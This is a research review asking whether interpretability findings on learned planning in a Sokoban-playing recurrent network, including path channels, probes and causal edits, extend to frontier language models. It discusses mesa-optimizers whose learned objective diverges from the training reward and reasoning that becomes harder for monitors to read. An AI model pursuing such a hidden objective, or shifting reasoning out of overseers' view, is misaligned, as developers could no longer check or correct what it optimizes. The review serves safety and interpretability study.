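# Do findings about learned search in toy networks extend to frontier language models?

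## What learned search is and how toy networks differ from frontier models

In learned search, a neural network generates candidate sequences of actions, evaluates them and selects among them, using a computation it acquired in training rather than one a programmer wrote. Researchers have looked for it mostly in small networks that solve puzzles. One such puzzle is Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network that solved 99% of test levels. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how a network of the same design internally plans its box pushes before making them.

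OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. The best earlier bound was 240. Astra, which writes code and proofs, is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general language models of its time, pretrained on broad data and then trained further. The Sokoban network is a toy setting, meaning a small network trained from scratch on one artificial task whose correct solutions are known. Finding a proof seems to require working out at least as much in advance as solving a box puzzle does. Researchers disagree about whether the two systems do this through the same kind of internal computation.

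### Planning, search and mesa-optimizers

A network plans, in the sense used here, if it forms possible future action sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. These three conditions come from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025). Earlier definitions also required an explicit world model, a separate component that predicts how the environment responds to each action. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement because the Sokoban network has no such component, so requiring one would rule out planning by definition.

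Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish having a plan from searching. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as producing several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. A network that kept revising a single plan would therefore have a plan without searching. This may be true of their Sokoban network, which they conclude, with low confidence, does not search in the strict sense. Bush and colleagues, however, describe the procedure in a very similar network as strongly resembling a search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Part of the disagreement about learned search is therefore already present in toy networks.

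Alignment researchers took up learned search largely because of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of outputs, plans or strategies for elements that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. The training algorithm is an optimizer, since it searches over the network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) for settings that score well on the training objective. The trained network may be an optimizer too, in which case they call it a mesa-optimizer. Its objective may differ from the training objective.

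Their example of such a difference is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In training, reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate competently to the red objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues see two safety problems here. A system may run a powerful optimization procedure that its programmers never intended, and the procedure may aim at something other than the specified reward. Learned search makes the second problem worse than ordinary malfunction, because an agent that works out new routes to its goal can stay effective in places it never encountered in training. To show that a network is a mesa-optimizer, one would have to find its objective as well as evidence of search.

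### Search and stored heuristics

Two networks can solve the same maze in different ways. If the route to the exit is left, right, right, one network might store those turns. Another might hold a map of the passages, follow each branch in its activations, and take the branch that reaches the exit. Both behave identically on this maze. If the second passage is then blocked and a longer route opened, only the network with the map finds the detour, because the other follows its stored turns into the new wall.

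Real cases fall between these extremes. A network might learn rules of thumb, such as "prefer the corridor that heads towards the exit", that solve most mazes but fail on some. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) raises the possibility that language models rely on a very large collection of such heuristics and do nothing that should be called search. A large enough collection could be very hard to distinguish from search by behaviour alone.

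Why would training produce one and not the other? Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model. Suppose that training has a total of P bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit halves the set of remaining possibilities, and that the environment contains N situations which each need a different policy. Building a search procedure that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x). Training divides what is left among the N situations, so each one receives:

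(P − f(x)) / N + x

As an invented example, suppose P is 1,000 and a search procedure worth 20 bits uses up 400 of it. With 10 situations, pure heuristics do better, giving each situation 100 bits against the searching network's 80. With 100 situations, search does better, with 26 bits against 10. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and it leaves out the computation needed to run the search each time. They expect pressure for fast computation to favour heuristics worked out in advance. Still, the model gives a reason to think that the variety of the training data matters, and a frontier model's data are far more varied than a set of box puzzles.

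Researchers also disagree about what should count as evidence. For Hubinger and colleagues, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without optimizing for anything. Guez and colleagues deliberately relied on behaviour instead, looking for three signs of planning: generalization to new layouts, learning from relatively little data, and better performance with extra computation time. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. For many practical purposes it probably should not. Internal structure matters more for the red-door problem, because the worry is about situations in which nobody has yet observed the network's behaviour.

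### How the networks compute

A neural network processes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using learned weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. A forward pass is one run from input to output, and its serial depth is the number of computation steps that must happen one after another.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer updates these lists in two steps. An attention step brings in information from the lists of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each list separately. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every possible next token, so one pass through the layers, called a forward pass, yields one token.

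A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly and carries a memory, called its hidden state, from each application to the next. The Sokoban network has three recurrent layers and runs them three times per move, which gives nine sequential layers of computation. Its hidden state then carries over to the next move. Hubinger and colleagues expected such memory to favour search, since a network that can save intermediate results has longer to finish a computation.

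Search is harder for an ordinary transformer to implement, as NicholasKees and janus point out. The number of layers caps the serial steps it can take to compute each token. The layers also don't share weights, so a routine that judges how good a position is would need a separate copy in every layer that uses it. Looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers several times for each token, loosen both limits.

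Toy networks and frontier models differ in training as much as in structure. Pretraining adjusts a language model's weights so that it predicts the next token across a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the choices that earned reward more likely. Outcome reinforcement rewards only the final result, whatever steps led to it. The model typically writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its answer.

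### Search inside a forward pass and search in text

Much of the dispute depends on where the search happens. A language model with a chain of thought can search in its written text, where the candidates, evaluation and selection are all visible. For example, it can write down a possible lemma, test it on a small case, drop it when it fails and try another. The model reads each token back in before producing the next, so a long chain of thought can link thousands of forward passes, and the serial depth of one pass no longer limits the whole computation.

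Search inside a forward pass leaves no written trail. The candidates would exist only as activations, and the first visible sign would be the chosen token. The Sokoban network writes no text, so the findings about it concern this hidden kind of search. They apply imperfectly to a single forward pass of a transformer, because the Sokoban network's hidden state lets it keep refining a plan from one move to the next. A transformer can also use activations from earlier tokens, but in the standard design this information only moves from earlier layers to later ones. A result computed in a late layer can return to the first layer only if the model writes it out as a token.

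A frontier model can therefore visibly backtrack in its text without doing any search within a forward pass, and failing to find search within a pass would not show that the model cannot search. Bush and colleagues connect their Sokoban results to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning and shows similar self-correction. The comparison is suggestive, but R1 corrects itself in its written reasoning, while the Sokoban network revises its plans in its activations. Models can also differ in how much of their reasoning they write out. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and partly attributes this to Astra solving problems with fewer written steps, which would leave more of the work inside the forward passes.

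Researchers can study the hidden kind with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations, such as whether a box will leave a given square and in which direction. Bush and colleagues use linear probes, which only take weighted sums of activations and so have little capacity to work out the answer themselves. They also train comparison probes on the raw picture of the board. If the probe on the activations does far better, the network has probably computed the information itself.

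A successful probe shows only correlation. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a probe that seems to read king safety from a chess network's activations. It might instead be detecting the number of pieces left on the board, which tends to correlate with king safety. Researchers can test for causation with a causal intervention, in which they change an internal activation or weight and observe whether behaviour changes as predicted. In activation patching, a common version, the replacement activation comes from another run of the same network. Taufeeque and colleagues call a plan causally represented only if a simple model can read it from the activations and editing the activations changes the network's actions accordingly.

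Even interventions can miss learned search. The search might work on constraints or compressed concepts, as when people plan a trip around the only available flight, and an experiment that looks for complete candidate routes would not detect it.

### Four differences

The table compares GPT-6 Astra with the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024. The Astra column draws on OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure prepared for the European Union, and on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

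| | Sokoban network | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 900,000 generated levels of one game, each a 10×10 grid with four boxes | More than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than 1 billion images, plus audio and video; sources include web pages, source code, partners' archives and synthetic data |
| Scale | 1,285,125 parameters (weights); 2.003 billion game steps of training | Parameter count and training compute undisclosed |
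| Architecture | Recurrent and convolutional (the same small filter scans every part of the grid); nine layers in sequence per move | Reportedly recurrent; numbers of layers and loops undisclosed |
| Objective | Reinforcement only: −0.1 per step, +1 for a box on a target, −1 for removing it, +10 for finishing the level | Pretraining on broad data, then reinforcement learning that trains the model to reason in a chain of thought; rewards undisclosed |

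The Sokoban network and Astra differ greatly in data, scale, architecture and objective. If a finding from Sokoban failed to appear in Astra, we couldn't tell from these two systems alone which difference was responsible.

The data differ in kind as well as amount. Taufeeque and colleagues could run a conventional search program on the puzzles and compare the network's behaviour with optimal solutions. No such program exists for finding the best way to write a legal brief. Text also comes largely from people, who plan. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behaviour might require something like the process of human judgement. If so, pretraining could encourage search in a way that has no counterpart in Sokoban. The training objectives differ a little less than they seem to, because the Sokoban network earns some reward for each box it places along the way, not only for the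 final outcome.

Outsiders know little about the right-hand column. The European form requires only ranges, and its top bracket is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so the true figure could be 11 trillion or many times that. The form doesn't include how much of the data each source contributed, and the system card's short section on training omits the model's size and architecture. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 is no more detailed, describing the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material.

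The architecture row is the least certain. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) treats Astra as a model with a loop in it, but its discussion of how many times the loop runs is inference. It also reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI clarified that Astra's hidden serial depth is not substantially larger than that of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. This is a useful relative bound, but it doesn't give a figure for the depth. Outside researchers can't settle the matter by experiment, because probes and interventions require access to a model's activations, and OpenAI keeps Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of its weights) encrypted and under restricted access.

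## What was found inside the Sokoban network

Outside researchers can study the Sokoban network, unlike Astra, because Taufeeque and colleagues released their trained copy in 2024. It has since become one of the best understood examples of planning in a neural network, and the findings about it are the main ones people propose to extrapolate to language models.

Guez and colleagues created the design, which they named the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). An LSTM is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what enters, stays in and leaves its memory. In a ConvLSTM, the memory is a stack of grids, called channels, that each match the layout of the board. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, so together they hold 96 numbers for every square. An update at one square depends mostly on that square and its eight neighbours, although the network also passes around a rough summary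 of the whole board.

The full name of the network is DRC(3,3), for three layers that run three times per move. Each run through the layers is a tick. If f is one tick, i_t is the encoded picture of the board at move t, and s is the hidden state, then:

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

After the third tick, the network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of future reward. Guez and colleagues made the network model-free, with no built-in world model or search procedure.

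The DRC nevertheless did better than networks designed for planning. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of the standard test levels. A network that rolls out imagined futures using a learned model of the game solved 84%, and one whose structure copies a classical planning algorithm solved 56%. The DRC also coped with more boxes than it was trained on, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes instead of four. However, a deep network with no recurrence solved 96% of the standard levels, so most of them don't require a memory that persists between moves.

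### Thinking time and pacing

To test whether the trained network could use extra computation, Guez and colleagues made it wait for up to ten steps before its first move. The board doesn't change during these steps, but the network keeps updating its hidden state. Waiting improved performance by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels, which a smaller DRC had failed to solve in ten attempts. An LSTM without the grid-shaped memory did not improve with waiting.

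Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar gain of 4.7% from six waiting steps in their copy of the network, and the gain declined slightly beyond 16 steps. Much of the benefit seems to come from avoiding early mistakes. The network solved some levels only when it had the extra time. Without it, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early in those levels, which can block the remaining boxes.

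The network sometimes creates this extra time on its own by moving the player in a circle back to its starting point without touching a box, even though each step reduces the reward. The researchers call this pacing and recorded 13,702 such cycles on the medium levels, most of which started within the first five steps.

Pacing could simply be a mistake, but several results suggest otherwise:

- Six forced waiting steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles.
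- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the network then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- On hard levels, the plan that a probe could read was worse than usual when a cycle began, and it improved about 60% faster per step during cycles than at comparable moments outside them.
- The researchers trained new versions that could choose to wait, at a lower cost than moving. These versions waited more as waiting got cheaper, while the total time spent on cycles and waiting stayed roughly constant.

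Some cycles are probably still accidental, since the improvements inside and outside cycles overlap considerably. The network doesn't seem to keep track of whether it is pacing, because a probe trained to detect this did poorly. Pacing is probably a habit that training reinforced because it gave the plan time to develop.

### Reading the plan

The behaviour suggests planning, but Bush and colleagues wanted evidence from inside the network. They trained their own DRC(3,3) and looked in turn for their three conditions: forming plans, evaluating them and acting on them.

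For the first condition, the researchers guessed that the network would plan square by square, and trained linear probes for two concepts: the direction from which the player will next step onto a square, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. A probe for a single square maps 32 activations to these five values, so it has only 160 weights. A larger version covers a 3×3 patch and has 1,440.

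Both probes trained on the network's activations did far better than probes trained on the raw board. The larger probe was barely better than the smaller one, which suggests that the network stores its prediction of what will happen at a square in the activations for that square. The comparison with the raw board slightly favors the network, since one square of the raw board contains almost no information about distant walls and targets. It does show that the network has brought such information to the right square, but not how.

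When the decoded values are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow from both ends over successive ticks, and several grow at once, so Bush and colleagues compare the process to parallel bidirectional search. Sokoban suits bidirectional search unusually well because the boxes and targets are obvious starting points.

The evidence for evaluation comes mainly from watching these routes change. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the player off from another box. Within a few ticks, it switched to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, it initially planned to push two boxes to the same target, then chose a different target for one of them. The network also found new routes when the researchers added a wall across its planned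 path. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it used the shortcut in some levels and kept to the old route in others. Bush and colleagues suggest that it may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones.

These examples are persuasive, but they were selected from levels that the researchers designed by hand. The evidence for the third condition is more systematic. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. They then used the probe's weights to edit the plan. They added the "never" pattern to squares on the short route and a direction pattern at the start of the long one. When they edited the third layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. For boxes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. Editing the first layer was less effective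 for boxes, with 56.2% compared with 31.5% for random patterns.

Bush and colleagues also saved the network every million training steps for the first 50 million. They found that it began to benefit reliably from waiting before it acted only once the probes could decode its plans well.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder version of the causal test on standard difficult levels, choosing the new direction without regard to whether it made sense. Edits based on the box probe changed the push as intended in 49.3% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. For the player's own movements, the corresponding rates were 7.1% and 20.7%. One likely reason for the failures is that editing one square leaves contradictory information on the others, which the network can use to restore its original plan. The plan clearly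 influences behaviour, but it is harder to overwrite than the handcrafted levels suggest.

### Path channels

Probes combine many activations, so they don't reveal which parts of the network it uses to plan. In their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many of them store parts of the plan directly. If a "box right" channel is strongly active on a square, a box that reaches that square will get pushed right. They call these path channels and count 59 of them: 20 for boxes, 10 for the player and 29 that combine several directions. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves further ahead. This lets the network plan two pushes through the same square at different times, keeping the later push in a long-term channel until the earlier one is done.

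Since the plan sits in particular channels, the researchers could read much of the planning procedure from the weights that connect them. These weights form kernels, small grids of numbers that the network applies in the same way at every square. The procedure works as follows:

1. **Starting.** Kernels that read the board activate path channels next to boxes, targets and the player.
2. **Extending.** Other kernels copy this activation to the next square along, forward from a box or backward from a target. Separate kernels let a path turn by passing activation to a channel for another direction. Their weights are smaller, so paths tend to go straight until something stops them.
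3. **Stopping and pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The kernels that extend a path also carry these values back along it, which erases the part that led to the obstacle.
4. **Competing.** Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so the strongest one wins.

Further channels then pick out the move planned for the player's current square and pass it to the output.

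Pruning lets the network backtrack. On one 20×20 level, a path growing backward from the target reaches a junction. It continues straight because the straight kernels are stronger, then hits a wall, turns and hits another. Negative values spread back from the second wall and weaken the path at the junction. The other branch then grows until it meets the path coming from the box.

The researchers tested this explanation by making the negative values at the second wall positive. The network then kept the dead-end path and planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which a plan suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower partly because those channels also use negative values for other purposes, such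 as competition between directions.

### A level with two equally good paths

The competition is clear in one simple level, where a box can reach its target by two equally long routes, down then right or right then down.

By the second tick of the first move, both routes are visible in the path channels. On the box's square, the "down" and "right" channels have similar activations. Over the next few ticks, the kernels extend both routes from the box and from the target, and turn them at the corners. By the last tick of the second move, the "down" channel is more active than the "right" channel on the box's square. This choice then spreads along the route, which settles during the third move.

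A small difference is enough to determine which channel prevails, because each channel strengthens itself and weakens the other. As an invented example, suppose that "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.50, and that each update sets a channel to 1.5 times its own value minus half the other's. The values are 0.53 and 0.49 after one update, and 0.83 and 0.19 after five. In the real network, the "down" channel strengthens itself slightly more than the "right" channel does, which breaks the tie.

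When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, neither route suppressed the other and both stayed active. This bears on whether the network searches, because it shows that in this level the network represents two candidate routes at once, compares their strengths and keeps one. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of several plans existing at once or of a mechanism for choosing between them, which was one reason they concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in the strict sense.

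### How well the explanation holds up

To test whether the path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what selected channels had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The 10.5% loss suggests that some useful memory lies outside the path channels they identified.

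They also edited channels to force a different move at 10,000 points in play, and compared the results with the best scores from the 2024 probes:

| What the researchers edited | Forced a different move |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next move to the output | 99.7% |
| Channels that pick out the next move at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
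| Player path channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe (2024) | 82.5% |
| Player probe (2024) | 20.7% |

The top two scores are unsurprising, since those channels come just before the output. Comparing the path channels with the probes is more informative. The path channels do slightly better than the probes for boxes, though the margins of error overlap. They do much better for the player, even though the test included moments when the player was pushing a box and the player channels don't matter. The researchers argue that the probes had partly relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

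A good explanation should also help to repair the network when it fails. The DRC trained only on 10×10 boards, and its output stage accepts no other size, so the researchers replaced that stage with a small probe. The network could then solve the backtracking level at 20×20 but not at 30×30 or 40×40, because activation in the path channels faded after 10 to 15 squares and long paths disappeared before they connected. Strengthening the weights that update the hidden state kept the paths active, and the network solved the 40×40 version. The paper's main text says the weights were strengthened by a factor of 1.4, but its appendix reports success with 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4. The repair followed from the explanation, but it is fragile and fails on much larger levels.

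The structure seems to recur across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points and labelled their channels automatically. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed clear competition between directions. The automatic labels only partly matched the researchers' own labels on the original network, so this replication is less detailed than the original analysis.

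The researchers couldn't label 21 of the network's 96 channels. They also don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle or the player by one square sometimes changes the plan.

### The learned evaluation and the reward

Path channels hold a rough evaluation of a route as well as the route itself. Targets add positive activation and obstacles add negative activation, and the network selects the path with the stronger activation. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to a learned value function, which estimates how much reward an action will lead to.

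This evaluation differs from the reward used in training. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1, ten times the one Guez and colleagues used, so a longer path should score lower, but the path channels don't represent this penalty. The network usually picks the shorter path anyway, because paths grow only a few squares per tick and the shorter one tends to connect first.

The researchers separated the effect of a path's length from the time it took to reach the target by loading two unfinished paths into the hidden state. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, and each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer path, which arrived with stronger activation. When the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network chose the shorter path. The choice depended on how soon and how strongly a path reached the target, which usually favours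 the shorter path in ordinary play.

The network estimates future reward accurately, and the researchers think this estimate probably comes from counting the active squares in the path channels. The network can therefore estimate a plan's reward without using that estimate to choose between paths.

This is a harmless version of the red-door problem. The learned evaluation agrees with the training reward in familiar situations but differs from it in one the researchers constructed. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer whose path channels serve as both its plan and its value function. The evidence that the network generates candidates and selects among them is strong. Its objective is harder to identify because the same activations represent both a route and its score. It is debatable whether this counts as the explicitly represented objective that Hubinger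 and colleagues' definition requires.

### Search or deeper feature extraction

Extra thinking time might help even if the network does not search. Running the same layers again makes the network deeper, and a deeper network can extract more complicated features from the current board. For example, it might learn to recognise a box that is about to block a corridor without evaluating any sequence of future moves.

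Bush and colleagues have some behavioural evidence against this. They built levels in which pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target blocks a corridor that the player needs to enter. The network solved at least half of these levels without waiting when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed one, two and three waiting steps to do so for corridors of 6, 10 and 14 squares. This fits a search that works backwards from the far end. However, the network passes detailed information mainly between neighbouring squares, so a longer corridor could slow it down even if it were only extracting features.

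The path channels provide a better answer because they show what the extra ticks compute. During those ticks, the network extends routes, erases dead ends and chooses between alternatives. Reversing the values at walls and cutting the connections between directions changed the plans as this account predicts. The extra ticks do extract deeper features, and in this network many of those features are partial plans.

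This still leaves open how much of the gain from waiting is due to search. A more direct test would disable pruning and competition, then measure how much of the gain disappeared. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the waiting time a level needed had little relation to the number of positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. This is evidence against the network examining positions one at a time, but it is less of a problem for the parallel process the later paper describes, in which many routes can grow at once.

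Finding a plan in a network's activations doesn't establish that the network computed it by pruning and comparing routes, as the DRC does. Taufeeque and colleagues also probed a deep network with no recurrence and could read future box movements from it about as well as from the DRC. That network builds its plan in a single pass through its layers and starts again at every move. The account of path channels covers only the DRC, so it doesn't show whether the non-recurrent network plans the same way.

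## The view that the findings carry over

Researchers who expect results like these to apply to language models rely on several assumptions, and an exchange from October 2023 shows the main ones. In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, Bloom and Bailey (2023) studied a small transformer that predicts the moves of an agent in a grid world. The agent sees a ball or a key, walks down a corridor and turns towards the matching object. A reader, Charlie Steiner, doubted that "such a toy model" was of interest for alignment. Bloom replied that this depends on whether the same rules govern toy models and larger ones, whether studying toy models helps to uncover those general principles, and whether the principles are worth knowing. Bloom expected insights from this network to transfer because it is a transformer, predicts the next token as language models do, and has over a million parameters.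 In the post itself, Bloom and Bailey were more cautious, saying they were less sure about the link to language models than about their basic results.

The Sokoban network is about the same size, but it isn't a transformer and it learned from reward, not from predicting tokens. MemoryDT only has to check whether two objects match, which doesn't require search. So of these two toy networks, the one that looks more like a language model is not the one in which researchers have found planning. The case for extending the Sokoban findings to language models therefore needs more than resemblance. At its strongest, it combines premises from several groups:

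1. Ordinary training can produce a network that searches internally for ways to reach a goal, even though nobody built in a planner. Taufeeque and colleagues hold this and offer the Sokoban network as the example.
2. Frontier models go through training that favours planning for the same reasons. Bush and colleagues suggest this when they compare their agent with DeepSeek-R1.
3. Different networks trained on similar problems tend to find similar algorithms. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed this for networks that recognise images.
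4. Researchers need to test methods for detecting search on networks simple enough to check, which for now means small ones. Bloom holds a version of this, as do several groups that train networks on mazes and Sokoban.

On this view, frontier models probably contain learned search like that in toy networks, and the methods used to find it in toy networks are a good starting point for finding it in frontier models.

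None of these researchers asserts the whole argument, and most of them qualify the part they do assert.

### The existence proof

When Hubinger and colleagues described mesa-optimizers in 2019, they had no example of one. Taufeeque and colleagues mention a later candidate, a transformer that fits a linear regression to the examples in its input, but object that this isn't agentic behaviour. Their own network acts in an environment, and they say it settles "in the affirmative" whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist.

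The Sokoban network is a counterexample to the claims that reinforcement learning only ever produces heuristics and that a network can't search unless a programmer gives it a planner. So we can't rule out internal search in a frontier model just because nobody designed it to search. The example doesn't show how likely such search is or what its goal would be.

Even this modest conclusion depends on the Sokoban network counting as a learned optimizer, which is debatable because of its objective. Very simple systems can also fit that label. *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends* describes the network that started this line of research at FAR AI, the organisation behind the Sokoban studies. It was trained on 9×9 mazes with only one route between any two points. It appears to mark the dead ends and spread those marks back along the passages, waiting at each junction until only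 one branch is left. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer", since it can connect any two points, but "not very useful" for studying more capable mesa-optimizers because its range of goals is so limited. Sokoban is much harder, but a network that only ever puts boxes on targets also has a narrow range of goals. It is better evidence that training can produce search than that it can produce the broad, unintended goals that worry alignment researchers.

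The Sokoban researchers claim less about language models than the phrase "existence proof" might suggest. Taufeeque and colleagues write that modern AI agents appear to reason, but that it is "unresolved" whether they internally optimize a goal. They also describe the gap between their network's learned evaluation and its reward as benign. In an earlier post, *Pacing Outside the Box*, FAR AI announced the network as the first clear-cut mesa-optimizer available for study, although the accompanying paper still expressed doubt that it searched in the strict sense. In the comments, a reader called the original design one of the best instances of a mesa-optimizer. The research team replied more cautiously that it was a really good "candidate" and that it remained to be seen how good.

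### Shared training pressure

The claim that search is likely in frontier models, and not merely possible, needs a reason why their training would favour it. Bush and colleagues' comparison of their agent with DeepSeek-R1 suggests that planning helps wherever early mistakes make the outcome much worse, so rewarding good outcomes strengthens any computation that catches mistakes in advance.

This is evidence of internal search in frontier models only if the same pressure produces the same kind of computation in them. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that it does: Bush and colleagues' agent thinks inside its policy, the function that chooses actions, whereas written reasoning is a series of actions that the policy chooses.

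Hanna and Corrado ask when reward alone would favour thinking as an action, given that a thought earns nothing and leaves the outside world unchanged. In their model, an agent in situation s also has a thought state τ, which for a language model is the reasoning it has written so far. At each step it either acts or thinks. Let v(s, τ) be the reward the agent can expect if it continues with its current policy, q(s, τ, a) the reward it can expect if it first takes action a, and γ a number below 1 that discounts delayed rewards. A step of training that improves the policy will switch from acting to a thought that changes τ to τ′ only if:

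γ v(s, τ′) > q(s, τ, a) for every action a

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the best immediate action is worth 0.5. A thought that leads to a state worth 0.7 has a value of 0.63, so training favours thinking first. If the thought leads to a state still worth 0.5, its value is 0.45, and training favours acting at once. Training therefore favours thinking only if the agent already behaves better after the thought than before it. A perfect agent would never think, because thinking would only delay its reward.

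This makes the starting point decisive, and pretraining seems to give language models a good one. Hanna and Corrado asked 11 open models to add five four-digit numbers, with and without intermediate steps in the prompt. The steps helped every model, and raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 5% to 96%. But the researchers supplied the correct partial sums, so the test shows that good thoughts are useful but not that the models would have produced them. Hanna and Corrado also trained a small transformer to imitate an agent walking to either of two corners of a grid, then rewarded it only for visiting both in order. It learned fastest when it could output the signal for each corner as a thought. Networks without the pretraining never learned the task, with or without thoughts.

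The Sokoban network started from random weights and learned to plan from reward alone, whereas R1 could draw on abilities it already had from pretraining. The network's search and R1's written self-correction may therefore have different origins. The argument still gives reason to expect that reinforcement learning on tasks requiring foresight will strengthen some way of working out consequences before committing to an answer. It leaves open whether a frontier model will do this in its text or within a forward pass, since a model that can write down its candidates may have little need to keep them in its activations.

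Bush and colleagues cite R1 as a reason to study how planning abilities arise, but they don't claim that it plans the way their agent does. They also report evidence of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban network and in a DRC that plays a simple version of Pac-Man, which broadens the finding somewhat. But they say it is still unanswered whether "a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment".

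### Universality

Even if frontier models learn to search, they could do it quite differently from the Sokoban network. The universality hypothesis gives a reason to expect some similarity. Olah and colleagues' version says that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. A feature is a property of the input that part of a network responds to, such as a curve in an image, and a circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. They found curve detectors in four image networks with different designs, but called their evidence "anecdotal".

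They also wrote that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and use it for every model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models particularly important to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. Universality might also hold only in part, so that some lessons transfer and researchers have to learn others from scratch.

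How much the Sokoban findings could tell us about language models depends on what networks converge on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, distinguishes weak from strong universality. Under weak universality, networks converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently. A language model might then also extend partial plans from both ends and erase the ones that fail, so researchers would know what kind of process to look for. Under strong universality, the encodings converge too, and detailed findings and methods may transfer more readily. It is hard to imagine this happening with path channels, which hold one number for each square of a board, because a task like planning a legal brief has no squares.

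The best direct support is that four additional networks trained by Taufeeque and colleagues developed similar planning mechanisms. But those networks had the same architecture, game and objective as the original. Evidence from language models is more mixed. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compares two code models and reports that both have circuits for the same concepts, but that the circuits differ in location and organisation. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* reports that models in the Qwen family use a consistent circuit to compare numbers, while models from other families use qualitatively different methods. If this pattern is typical, it is a problem for extrapolating from Sokoban, because the most detailed findings there concern how the network organises its computation.

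Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, defend a broader kind of extrapolation. They argue that studying networks simple enough to analyse mathematically reveals mechanisms to look for in realistic ones, much as physicists built intuitions about more complicated systems by studying the hydrogen atom. Their theory mainly concerns how training proceeds and the coarse statistics of what networks learn, not which planning algorithm a network ends up with. They concede that each nonlinear toy model captures only part of the learning process. They also expect a theory of realistic networks to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, and a network trained on a single box puzzle could be one of them.

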